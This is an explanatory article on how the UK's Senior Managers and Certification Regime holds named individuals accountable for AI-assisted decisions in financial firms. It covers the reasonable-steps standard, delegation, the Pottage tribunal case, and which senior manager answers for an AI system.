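# Personal accountability for AI-assisted decisions under financial accountability regimes

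## What is a financial accountability regime?

A financial accountability regime is a set of rules that assigns responsibilities in a financial firm to named individuals and lets a regulator sanction them personally. The most developed is the United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR). It is run jointly by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. Australia and several other countries have similar regimes.

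Suppose a lender uses a statistical model to decide who gets a personal loan. After an update, the model starts handling self-employment income incorrectly, and over four months it refuses 6,000 people who met the lender's own criteria. Nobody at the lender chose to refuse them. A data team built the model, a vendor supplied the credit records, a committee approved the update, and the staff who dealt with applicants only relayed the model's decisions. The lender will have to remedy the harm to its customers. Under an accountability regime, the regulator can also ask which named person ran the part of the business where this happened, and whether that person did enough to prevent it.

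### Why the regimes exist

Before 2016 British regulators vetted people for certain jobs in finance but struggled to hold any of them responsible for failures afterwards. The 2008 crisis forced the government to rescue several large banks. In 2012 it emerged that traders at Barclays and other banks had for years submitted false figures to shift Libor, an interest rate benchmark used to price loans and derivatives around the world. Regulators imposed their heaviest penalties on the banks, and few senior executives paid anything.

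Parliament responded by setting up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance of what went on below them, or by pointing to a collective decision for which no one person could answer. The Commission's remedy was to record in advance who is in charge of what. If something then goes wrong, the person named can't just say "I didn't know", but has to explain why they didn't. A committee may still make the decision, but one of its members is responsible for the subject.

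Parliament wrote the regime into law in late 2013. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) attributes the statute's level of detail to low public confidence in financial regulation at the time. The regime began applying to banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms in March 2016, to insurers in December 2018 and to most other financial firms in December 2019.

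The old excuses that a manager didn't know about a problem, or that many people shared responsibility for it, both apply rather well to automated systems. A manager can truthfully not know why a model refused a given applicant, and dozens of people will have helped build, buy, test and approve the model.

### The parts of the SM&CR

Senior managers are at the top. A firm needs the regulator's approval before it gives anyone a senior management function, one of a numbered list of roles such as chief executive (SMF1), chief risk officer (SMF4) or chief operations officer (SMF24). The firm and the regulator both assess whether the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness.

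Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which records what he or she is answerable for. The regulators publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities", each of which a firm must give to a senior manager. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) repeats the main criterion for choosing the holder, who should be the most senior employee or officer responsible for managing that area.

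Banks, insurers and "enhanced" firms (the FCA's term for larger firms of other kinds) also keep a management responsibilities map. It sets out all the statements alongside the firm's reporting lines and committees, so that gaps or overlaps can be spotted before they cause problems. In the lender's case, an investigator would start with these two documents to find who was responsible for consumer lending, model risk or technology on the day of the update.

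Certified staff rank below the senior managers and have jobs that allow them to do significant harm to the firm or its customers. They include mortgage advisers and people who approve or monitor trading algorithms. The firm, rather than the regulator, vets them every year and issues a certificate. Several firms told the government in its 2025 consultation that the certificate had become a formality. Firms that want less paperwork have reason to say so, but their comments are still an early warning that checks on individuals can become routine.

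The conduct rules apply most widely, covering nearly everyone except ancillary staff such as cleaners and receptionists. They require people to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence, to be open with the regulators, and to treat customers fairly. Further rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business effectively and to make sure it meets the regulators' requirements. When senior managers delegate, they must choose an appropriate person and oversee the work.

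The FCA or PRA can publicly censure a senior manager, impose an unlimited fine, suspend, restrict or withdraw the manager's approval, or ban the manager from working in the industry. The firm may not pay the fine for them. The most distinctive ground for these sanctions is the duty of responsibility, under which a senior manager can be sanctioned if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

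### Firm, individual, court

There are several kinds of liability, with different tests and consequences. The firm's own liability is the broadest. If the lender broke the FCA's rules, the FCA can fine it and order it to compensate customers without identifying a culpable individual. Refused applicants can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and some may be able to sue the lender.

The senior manager's regulatory liability is separate from the firm's and does not follow automatically from it. The regulator has to bring a case against the manager and show a personal failing. If it succeeds, the manager may lose money, reputation or a career, but does not get a criminal record. Any fine does not go to the applicants.

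Criminal liability is much narrower. The 2013 legislation created an offence, with a maximum of seven years in prison, for senior managers of banks and similar institutions whose reckless decisions cause the institution to fail. Rejecting good customers because of a faulty model would fall well short of this offence, although someone who lied about the system could still be prosecuted for ordinary crimes such as fraud. Customers normally bring civil claims against the firm, which may in turn sue a director who neglected duties owed to it.

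So the lender could compensate all 6,000 applicants and pay a large fine while its senior managers face no proceedings, if they took reasonable steps.

### The 2026 reforms

The government and the regulators are overhauling the regime to halve its administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. The regulators published the first phase on 22 April 2026, and most of it took effect two days later.

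Many of the changes to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime are administrative. A firm with an unexpected vacancy used to have twelve weeks to find a candidate and get approval. It now has twelve weeks to apply for approval, and a stand-in can fill the role until the regulator decides. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) confirms that the senior managers' conduct rules apply to the stand-in during that time. Criminal records checks stay valid for six months instead of three. Firms can include the yearly certification in staff appraisals and send the certificate by email. Since 10 July 2026, certain size thresholds for "enhanced" firms have been 30% higher, and firms no longer have to issue overlapping certificates, a change the FCA expected to remove about 15% of certified roles.

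None of these measures deals with AI, but the new timetable for Statements of Responsibilities could affect accountability for it. Firms used to send the regulator an updated statement whenever a manager's duties changed. They now have up to six months, and if the duties changed more than once in that time, they need send only the latest version. Responsibility for a model could pass from the chief risk officer to the chief operations officer and then to a third person within six months, and the regulator might never receive the statement showing that the chief operations officer held it. Firms must still keep the full record, so an investigator could reconstruct the sequence, but only by relying on the firm's own files.

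The second phase needs an Act of Parliament. The UK government intends to remove the certification regime from statute, as well as the detailed provisions on Statements of Responsibilities, conduct training and breach reporting, and let the regulators write their own rules on these subjects. For some senior roles, a firm would only have to notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. People appointed this way would still be senior managers with the same duties. The regulators also plan to review whether there are too many senior management functions. Some firms and trade bodies warned the government that cutting too many could leave gaps in complex groups or overburden the remaining senior managers.

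### What counts as an AI-assisted decision

An AI-assisted decision is one that an automated system recommends, prepares or takes, whether or not a person signs it off. The most useful way to classify these decisions comes from Sheldon Mills's *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), which the FCA's board commissioned and which is usually called the Mills Review. It adapts a scheme from Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts systems by what is left for the human to do. Each label describes the human's role, so a "consultant" is a human whom the system consults.

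| Human role | What the AI does | Example from the Mills Review | The same role at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request with a defined task | Summarises product terms | Summarises an applicant's bank statements for an underwriter |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products while the user refines the search | Works through an affordability assessment with the underwriter |
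| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and makes recommendations, with guidance from the person | Builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Recommends refusal; the underwriter decides |
| 4. Approver | Prepares or starts an action; the person authorises key steps | Prepares an application or transfer for approval | Drafts the refusal and sends it once the underwriter approves |
| 5. Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance; the person monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review | Grants and refuses loans alone; a manager reads a weekly report |

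The operator level is a borderline case under the definition. A summary of bank statements is not a recommendation, but an underwriter may refuse a loan because the summary left out the applicant's second income. The change from consultant to approver is larger than the table suggests, because an approver only has to accept a decision that a consultant would have to make. An underwriter who approves 200 refusals an hour has 18 seconds for each and, though formally an approver, is in practice close to an observer.

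Mills expects few parts of finance to become entirely autonomous, and does not predict that every use of AI will move up the levels. The levels have no legal force. The review concludes that the senior managers regime still applies as systems become more autonomous, though firms and regulators have yet to work out how.

### How widely firms use AI

The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figures were 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators cautioned that the mix of firms and the scope had changed. A worldwide survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*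 (2026), found that 81% of firms were adopting AI and 40% had reached an advanced stage, according to Mills.

Estimates of AI adoption depend on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, when the Bank and FCA's latest figure was 75%. Property companies explain part of the gap, and small firms probably explain much of the rest, since across the economy larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The 86% figure applies to the firms that replied, not to British finance as a whole.

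It is harder to establish how many uses run without human sign-off. In the 2026 survey, 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that can pursue a goal and take actions in other software. About 80% used agents, all or nearly all of them to support people's decisions. In 46% of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules, and in 22% they acted with some independence but needed human approval for certain steps. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. A firm can fall into several of these categories, so the percentages cannot be added together.

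Firms are most cautious about using AI agents to move money. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to a Financial Times story that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

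The share of decisions that no person signs off is unknown, but it is very likely well above what the figures on agents suggest. The lender's model, for example, is a scoring model, not an agent. Lenders used such models long before AI agents, and a firm could use one to make thousands of automatic refusals a week without being counted in the 2%. The 2024 survey asked about AI uses of every kind, and Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55% of those uses involved some degree of automated decision-making. That figure is two years old and counts uses, while the newer ones count firms, so they do not form a trend.

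Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier. ifeng.com reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A senior manager may therefore have to answer for a model that nobody at the firm can fully explain.

Firms' internal controls are also uneven. In the same survey, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy, set of principles or standard, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and around half periodic reviews. The lender would not have found the misread income field by having a policy document, but it might have found it within a week if someone had been watching the refusal rate for self-employed applicants.

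## What does the reasonable-steps standard require?

The standard comes from a few lines of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the main statute on British financial regulation. Section 66A defines the misconduct for which the FCA can take action against a person, and section 66B does the same for the PRA in almost identical words. To establish misconduct, a regulator can show that the person broke one of its conduct rules, was "knowingly concerned" in a breach by the firm, or, in the case of a senior manager, failed in the duty of responsibility. A manager can fail in that duty without having known about the breach, whereas being knowingly concerned requires knowledge of what was going on.

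### The duty of responsibility

To succeed under the duty, the regulator must show that the firm broke a relevant requirement, that the senior manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

The regulator must first show that the firm breached a "relevant requirement", which means any requirement imposed by or under the Act, including the regulators' rulebooks, or by some other financial regulations. A bad result for customers is not enough to prove a breach. The lender in the example wrongly refused 6,000 people, but the FCA would still have to identify a rule that it broke, perhaps the rule that firms take reasonable care over their systems and controls. If the lender tested the update properly and monitored the results but still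 missed the error, there may be no breach, and so no basis for holding a manager responsible.

The manager can also contest this point separately from the firm. According to the FCA's penalties manual, *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, findings in proceedings before a court, a tribunal or the FCA's own decisions committee do not bind a senior manager who took no part in them. The lender's head of consumer lending could therefore argue that the lender broke no rule, even after the lender had lost that argument.

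To decide whether a manager was responsible for an activity, the FCA starts with the manager's Statement of Responsibilities and the firm's responsibilities map. It also looks at how the firm allocated work in practice, using minutes, emails, interviews and telephone recordings, and at how the manager's duties fitted with those of other senior managers. A statement that leaves out the lending model would not protect a manager who in fact ran it. CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) predicted that the statements would make responsibility hard to deny, so disputes would shift to whether the manager took reasonable steps. That prediction is plausible where one person clearly runs an activity, but less so where several people share it.

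To decide whether a senior manager took reasonable steps, the FCA asks what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that specific position, with those responsibilities and in all the circumstances. Doing their best is therefore not a defence for incompetent managers, though the FCA judges them by what could have been known at the time.

The Act refers to steps to avoid a breach occurring "or continuing", and the last two words matter a good deal for automated systems. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that the lender's update would misread self-employment income, but the error continued for four months, and by the third month there would have been complaints. A manager who could not reasonably have prevented the error may still have failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

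The duty covers only people whom a regulator has approved as senior managers, so it does not cover a stand-in who is filling a vacancy without that approval. The regulators' decision to apply the senior manager conduct rules to stand-ins therefore has a practical effect.

Even when all the elements are present, the regulator must be satisfied that action is appropriate. The FCA considers how serious the misconduct was, whether action against the firm would be better, and how senior the person is, since it takes a more serious view of misconduct by more senior people. It will not act against behaviour that it considers in line with its published guidance at the time. The regulator has six years to begin proceedings from the day it knew of the misconduct or had information from which it could reasonably have inferred it.

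### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof is on the regulator, though Parliament originally put it on the manager. As first worded, the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* made senior managers guilty once there was a breach in their area, unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps.

The industry strongly opposed this. The BSA, the building societies' trade body, called the reversal "contrary to fair justice" in *Strengthening accountability in banking*. An article on Mondaq describes fears that some people would turn down senior jobs, and that those who took them would want more pay or insurance for the added risk. It also notes that Germany already had a similar presumption and had used it successfully against executives, so the idea was workable. The government nevertheless announced in October 2015 that it would drop the reversal, and the present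 wording took effect on 10 May 2016, two months after the regime began.

Reasonable steps used to be a defence for the manager to establish. After a small change in wording, the regulator must also prove that the manager did not take them. The change matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the head of consumer lending remembers asking the data team about refusals every month, but kept no notes, and the team has since left. Under the original wording she would probably have lost. Now the FCA has to show that she did too little, and the missing notes are only one piece of evidence. Managers would still be wise to keep notes, because an investigator who finds no such questions in months of emails may well infer that the manager never asked any.

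The regulator makes the first decision itself. It must send the manager a warning notice stating any proposed penalty, and then a decision notice. The manager can then refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the regulators. The reforms the UK government announced in April 2026 include no change to the duty or the burden of proof.

### The senior manager conduct rules

The FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) sets out the four rules for senior managers, and the PRA's *Senior Manager Conduct Rules* match them. The first three require senior managers to take reasonable steps on control (SC1), compliance (SC2) and delegation (SC3). The fourth (SC4) requires them to disclose information that the regulators would reasonably expect to receive.

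These conduct rules can apply even when the firm has done nothing wrong, because they cover how the manager runs the area throughout the year. The duty of responsibility applies only when the firm has committed a breach, and concerns what the manager might have done about it. If the head of consumer lending handed the model to a data team and ignored it for a year, she could breach the delegation rule even if the model worked perfectly.

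The disclosure rule has no counterpart in the duty and does not refer to reasonable steps. It requires managers to volunteer information. A manager may normally assume that a colleague will report a matter in the colleague's own area, but the FCA expects the manager to ask if it is unclear whether anyone is dealing with it.

The FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* gives many examples of breaches. A manager can break the control rule by leaving reporting lines confused, failing to cover a risky vacancy, or keeping on a poor performer because of the money that person brings in. Under the compliance rule, managers must investigate suspected breaches and make sure there are clear procedures, though they don't have to design the controls themselves. When an independent review recommends improvements, they should carry out the reasonable ones in good time, and may weigh the cost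 against the benefit. In April 2026 the FCA added the example of a manager who does not take reasonable steps to make sure that staff and contractors pass on matters the firm must report. A senior manager who has not taken those steps could therefore be held responsible when an outside supplier notices a fault and doesn't report it.

Facts that support a case under the duty will often support one under the conduct rules too, so a regulator can choose between them. The PRA relied on the conduct rules against Hunter, a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank. Linklaters reports that the bank had exceeded limits on its exposure to connected borrowers after failing to identify the connections. The PRA found that Hunter had broken the control and compliance rules, as well as the general rule on skill, care and diligence. It had previously used the compliance rule to fine TSB's former chief information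 officer.

Whichever conduct rule it applies, the FCA looks for personal culpability, meaning behaviour that was deliberate or fell below what was reasonable in the circumstances at the time. It says it will not punish managers for the acts of others if the managers delegated and supervised properly, or simply because something went wrong in their area.

### What the regulators weigh

For the duty of responsibility, the FCA lists eighteen considerations in its penalties manual. They overlap a good deal and fall roughly into these groups:

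| Subject | What the FCA considers |
|---|---|
| The job | Executive or non-executive role; the scale and complexity of the business; time in post |
| Knowledge | What the manager knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns; efforts to understand the area |
| Judgement | Care in using the available information; whether the conclusion was reasonable; preparation for collective decisions |
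| Organisation | Clear reporting lines; checks on staff competence; adequate controls; use of the firm's procedures |
| Delegation | Whether delegating was reasonable; the delegate's suitability; the quality of oversight |
| Changes of post | Assessment of existing arrangements on arrival; orderly handovers |
| Response to problems | Timely and appropriate action on actual or suspected breaches |
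| Other law | Compliance with company law, the FCA's rules and, for some listed firms, the corporate governance code |

The considerations on understanding are the most detailed. The FCA asks whether the manager failed to get adequate reports, seek a proper explanation of a problem, obtain an independent expert opinion where needed, or assess the risks before letting the business expand. It also asks about unusually profitable activities, because managers in past banking scandals tended to question losses more closely than gains. A model that suddenly cuts a lender's bad debts deserves the same suspicion, because it may be rejecting applicants it should accept.

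The FCA does not weight these considerations and says that others may apply, so satisfying all of them does not guarantee that a manager has met the standard. A manager with clear reporting lines, good procedures and well-qualified staff may still fall short by ignoring one alarming report. Australia's statute lists reasonable steps, but the British statute does not.

The PRA's guidance for banks is its supervisory statement *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2018). According to Actuarial Post's *PRA documents on whistleblowing and SII for insurers*, the PRA's first guidance on its new power included examples of preventive steps and of how firms and individuals might evidence them. Andrew Bailey, the PRA's chief executive at the time, said that senior managers would be individually accountable if their areas failed to meet the PRA's requirements. His statement is too strong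 as a description of the present law, because a failure in a manager's area does not establish the case on its own.

A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* describes how the PRA took account of Hunter's position, responsibilities, knowledge, skills and experience in the Wyelands case. Personal experience may therefore raise the standard a manager has to meet. For example, a head of lending who used to build credit models might have to notice a fault that a career banker could reasonably miss.

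### Delegation

The FCA does not expect a senior manager to run a large bank's lending alone. Its guidance allows managers to delegate the investigation or resolution of an issue, or authority over part of the business, to their subordinates or others. The larger and more complex the business, the more it needs clear delegation, and the manager may need to record the delegate's duties and reporting line in writing.

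Before delegating, the manager must give the matter proper thought and have reasonable grounds for believing that the delegate can do the job. The FCA mentions competence, knowledge, skill, seniority and capacity, and it regards the delegate's past record as relevant. The delegate's available time also matters. For example, it would be unreasonable to give a complex or unusual problem to a compliance department staffed only for routine work without making sure that the department could cope. At the lender, a team of three excellent data scientists might be too small to monitor forty models. The same requirements apply when the delegate is an outside contractor.

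In the FCA's view, a manager who delegates work or authority remains responsible for it. The manager must receive reports and question them where appropriate. If progress is slow or the explanations are weak, the manager may have to challenge them and, if necessary, step in by adding resources, reassigning the work, or bringing in outside advice. If the concern is serious, stepping in can include suspending staff. A manager who is unsure how to handle a problem can talk to the FCA but remains responsible for handling it.

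Most of the FCA's examples of failure involve a manager losing interest. They include disregarding an issue after delegating it, not asking for adequate reports, not reviewing a contractor's performance, and accepting an implausible explanation without testing its accuracy. Avoiding the last failure is the most demanding, because a manager has to know enough to recognise that an explanation is implausible.

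This guidance refers throughout to an individual or individuals, in-house or outside, and to their seniority, skill and record. On that wording, the lender's head of consumer lending delegated to the people who built, bought and ran the model, not to the model itself. She would have to show that she had chosen those people well and supervised them.

### Pottage v FSA

The leading decision on how closely a senior manager must supervise a business predates the regime and concerns John Pottage, chief executive of UBS's wealth management business in Britain. He also held the approved role for apportioning responsibilities and overseeing controls. Several employees had used client accounts for unauthorised trades. Law Gazette reports that UBS settled with the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, in August 2009. UBS accepted that it had breached the principles on skill and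 care and on management and control, and agreed to pay an £8 million fine.

The FSA then decided to fine Pottage £100,000, although he had played no personal part in the compliance failures. According to Professional Adviser's *FSA loses supervision test case*, this was the first time the regulator had tried to punish a senior manager for inadequate supervision rather than for his own errors.

The FSA argued that there were serious flaws in the design and operation of the business's governance and risk management. According to Law Gazette's *Financial services*, the FSA's case was that Pottage should have made a better initial assessment when he took over and monitored the business continuously afterwards, and so realised sooner that it needed a "systematic overhaul". The consultancy Comsure reports that the FSA saw each compliance problem that came up while he was in charge as a warning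 of something wider, and thought he should have responded with a comprehensive review.

Pottage took the case to the Upper Tribunal and won. Pinsent Masons' *FSA "did not establish misconduct" from alleged CEO compliance failures, tribunal says* reports the ruling that the FSA "did not establish its case". The Tribunal wanted clear evidence that a reasonable chief executive would have done what the FSA said Pottage should have done, and did not find it. Although it did not need to, the Tribunal also ruled that the actions Pottage took before July 2007 to deal with the problems as they arose "were reasonable steps", as quoted in City AM's *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker*. He had identified the serious flaws and begun to remedy them within a reasonable time. The Tribunal directed the FSA to discontinue its action, and the FSA announced that it had done so on 23 April 2012, according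 to JD Supra.

A chief executive who meets related problems one at a time, among many others, may reasonably fix each one and only later conclude that they have a common cause. The FSA's argument was attractive in hindsight because, once UBS had admitted serious failings, every earlier problem looked like a sign of them. RPC's *Not so credible deterrence* explains that the Tribunal did not consider it beyond the bounds of reasonableness for Pottage to start the overhaul when he did. An earlier start might have been better, but there is usually a range of reasonable responses, and a manager's response needs only to fall within it.

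The Tribunal also took into account that Pottage was not a risk expert and that it was not his job to do a risk expert's work. But, as a legal commentary that Comsure republished sensibly argues, chief executives can rely on what their risk and compliance staff tell them only if they take reasonable steps to probe and verify it.

The decision still guides the standard because the test has changed little. The principle Pottage was accused of breaching required him to take reasonable steps to ensure that his business complied with regulatory requirements, and the present compliance rule requires essentially the same. The penalties manual applies the same test to the old principles and the new rules, which is whether the conduct fell below what was reasonable in all the circumstances at the time. Because the government abandoned the reversed burden of proof, the regulator still has to prove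 its case, which the FSA failed to do against Pottage.

Some changes have helped the regulator. Statements of Responsibilities now make it easier to show what a manager was in charge of, and the FCA's list expressly includes assessing existing arrangements on taking up a post. The Tribunal did not object to that expectation. It examined what Pottage did on his appointment and found it adequate for a new chief executive, according to an account on Citibank's website. His victory would therefore be of little help to a manager today who made no such assessment.

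### Neither a good outcome nor technical mastery

A senior manager can take reasonable steps and still have something go wrong. The FCA recognises in its guidance on delegation that managers' judgements will sometimes prove wrong, and it does not treat that as a breach if the manager considered the matter properly beforehand and reached a reasonable conclusion. A manager who paid no attention can breach the conduct rules even if nothing goes wrong.

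The manager does not have to be a technical expert. The FCA accepts that a manager is unlikely to master every aspect of a complex financial business. But the manager must know the business well enough to understand its risks, and must consider whether anyone on the team can explain a problem adequately. If nobody can, the manager should seek an independent opinion from elsewhere in the firm or outside it.

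Under this guidance, the lender's head of consumer lending would not need to know how the model calculates a score. But if refusals of self-employed applicants doubled in a month and the data team told her the increase was seasonal, she would have to ask for the previous year's figures.

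## Which senior manager answers for an AI system?

No British rule makes one senior manager responsible for a firm's AI. Senior managers are responsible for particular parts of the business, and one AI system may involve several of them. Suppose a bank's operations department buys a system that reads customers' documents, and the risk department validates it. The lending department then uses it to read payslips, the insurance department to assess claims, and the complaints department to sort letters. If the system misreads a common type of document, it will cause errors in three departments that neither bought nor tested it.

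At a large bank, the difficulty is usually that several people are responsible and each can argue that a colleague should have caught the error.

### The candidates

The chief operations officer (SMF24) runs the firm's internal operations and technology. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on this person in many firms, because the role normally covers technology systems. At the bank, the chief operations officer would have to account for the choice of supplier, the contract and the installation, but might know little about what makes a loan refusal wrong.

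The chief risk officer (SMF4) manages the firm's risk controls and the setting of its risk exposures, and so is the natural person to answer for independent testing and for limits on what the system may do. Having the same person run the system would be a poor idea, because a check is worth less when the checker depends on the system's success.

Heads of business lines choose to use the system for a particular purpose, and they see the results. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that anyone in charge of credit applications, insurance claims or complaints could be responsible for customer outcomes that AI now helps to produce. It doubts that such a manager could avoid responsibility by blaming the colleagues who run IT and risk. The point is largely untested, but the firm's opinion fits the duty of responsibility, which depends on who managed the activity where the breach occurred. If a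 bank wrongly refuses loans, that activity is lending, regardless of who bought the software.

The chief executive (SMF1) manages the whole business under the board's authority, and so has to answer mainly for whether the firm divided the work sensibly and whether anyone settled disputes between departments. The Pottage decision suggests that a tribunal would not expect a chief executive to do a specialist's job. But most small firms regulated only by the FCA have no SMF24 or SMF4, so the chief executive or another director may have to answer for everything from buying the system to monitoring it.

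At a large bank, the four could divide a system between them like this:

| Stage | Chief operations (SMF24) | Chief risk (SMF4) | Head of business line | Chief executive (SMF1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Supplier, contract, security | Whether the risk fits the firm's limits | Whether the business needs it | Very large or novel purchases |
| Testing | Whether it works with the firm's other systems | Independent validation | Whether the tests cover the department's real customers | Enough staff and money for testing |
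| Approval | Technical readiness | Conditions and limits on use | The decision to use it for this purpose | Disagreements between the others |
| Use | Keeping it running | Compliance with the limits | The decisions customers receive | Serious problems that reach the top |
| Monitoring | Faults and outages | Accuracy across the firm | Complaints and unusual results | Whether warnings reach the right person |

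This division is most likely to fail in monitoring. The operations department could report that the document reader never went down, and the risk department that it was 98% accurate, while most of the errors were in loan applications from self-employed people. Only the lending department would be well placed to notice, and it might assume that the risk department was checking. Addleshaw Goddard also raises the case of a senior manager who approved a tool but had no responsibility for how it performed afterwards. It advises managers to find out where their own areas use AI, and whether and how the firm's responsibilities map covers that use.

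### Whom firms name

In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, meaning their overall arrangements for governing AI. For accountability more generally, 72% named their executive leadership, and most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies.

These answers do not necessarily identify who is accountable for a particular AI system. Someone accountable for the framework may not be accountable for any specific system, and "executive leadership" is a group. If a firm names three people or bodies, an investigator still has to work out which individual was responsible.

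### A senior manager for AI?

One remedy would be to put a single person in charge. British regulators and firms were discussing this by 2021 in the Bank of England and FCA's forum on AI. *AI governance for financial services firms* (2021), a note on the forum's lessons, leaves each firm to choose between one senior manager, such as a chief AI officer, and several, depending on how mature its use of AI is and what skills its managers have.

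The regulators formally raised this question in October 2022 in a joint discussion paper, the Bank of England's *DP5/22*. According to PwC's *UK regulators explore artificial intelligence and machine learning*, they floated both a dedicated senior management function for AI and a new prescribed responsibility. A prescribed responsibility would be the smaller change, since an existing senior manager could take it on.

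Most of those who answered the paper's question to firms rejected even the smaller change. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which summarises the 54 responses to the paper, records objections that firms had too many uses of AI for one person to cover and that existing responsibilities already covered those uses. Many respondents wanted "local owners" in the business to stay accountable. Some objected to a rule about one technology, and two feared overburdening the chief operations officer, the person most likely to receive the new duty.

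The minority thought that a prescribed responsibility would give firms an incentive to take accountability for AI seriously, and two respondents liked the idea of a single point of contact for regulators. The size of the majority is weak evidence that it was right, because banks and industry bodies submitted more than two-fifths of the responses, and their executives would have carried the new liability. Several respondents also asked the regulators to clarify where accountability for AI sits within a firm, which suggests that existing arrangements may not make it clear.

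The regulators have not changed course since. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee's inquiry into AI in finance that senior managers should show that they understood and controlled the risks in their own areas, which needed no new function (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). His colleague Jessica Rusu said that the regime already had "enough regulatory bite" (The Stack, *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*). In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (April 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected the Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

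The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice. A month later, BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) wrote that these findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

The best argument for a dedicated role is that overseeing AI takes expertise that a head of lending or claims may never acquire. Someone who worked only on AI could see, for example, that three departments relied on the same document reader, and that an error in one probably meant errors in the others. That person also could not claim that the system was somebody else's responsibility. Guidance from IOSCO, the global body of securities regulators, supports the idea to some extent. According to Mondaq's *When AI meets the Consumer Duty*, it favours designated senior management to oversee the development, testing, deployment and monitoring of AI.

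But a head of lending who can say "that's the AI officer's system" has less reason to ask why loan refusals doubled last month, and the AI officer may not know enough about lending to notice that the refusals are unusual. The firm would have one clearly accountable person but worse supervision. This is a prediction about incentives, since nobody has tried both arrangements and compared them. It is plausible because senior bankers before 2016 often used the excuse that a problem was someone else's responsibility.

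The objection is strongest against a role that takes over responsibility for the AI systems themselves. It is much weaker if the named person answers for the firm's overall arrangements and the business heads remain responsible for their own systems. Large banks already have to divide responsibility this way for models.

### Model risk

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) took effect on 17 May 2024. Under SS1/23, a bank should give one or more senior managers overall responsibility for managing model risk, which is the risk of harm from a model's errors or from misuse of its output. The person should be the most senior individual responsible for the risks from the firm's models, and their Statement of Responsibilities should record the duty. *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's response to comments on the draft, reports that respondents agreed this would probably be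 the chief risk officer.

The job may include setting policies, assigning roles, and making sure that people independent of the developers validate each model. The senior manager may also have to review validation and audit reports, act promptly when risk exceeds the board's limits, and secure enough staff and adequate systems. The PRA also expects the firm to assess itself against the principles at least once a year, and the senior manager to make sure there are plans to fix any weaknesses.

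Other people keep their own duties. Each model's owner must ensure that someone monitors its performance, that it has been through the right validation, and that the firm's inventory describes it accurately. Users must use the model only for its intended purpose and allow for its known limitations, while developers are responsible for its design and testing. The PRA states that naming a senior manager for the framework does not reduce the responsibilities of the business. On paper, this addresses the worry about disowned systems, though a head of lending could still neglect a model in practice.

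If the lender in the running example were a large bank, the chief risk officer would have to explain why the firm's procedures allowed an update that hadn't been tested on self-employed applicants. The model's owner would have to explain four months of poor monitoring, and the head of consumer lending would still have to account for the refusals.

The statement does not cover many lenders, however. It applies only to British banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, and only if they have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It excludes insurers and credit unions. Addleshaw Goddard points out in a separate briefing that the FCA has no equivalent for the firms it alone supervises. A non-bank lender could therefore run the same model with no named person responsible for model risk. The statement also sets expectations, not rules, and failing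 to meet them is probably not enough by itself to establish the breach that the duty of responsibility requires.

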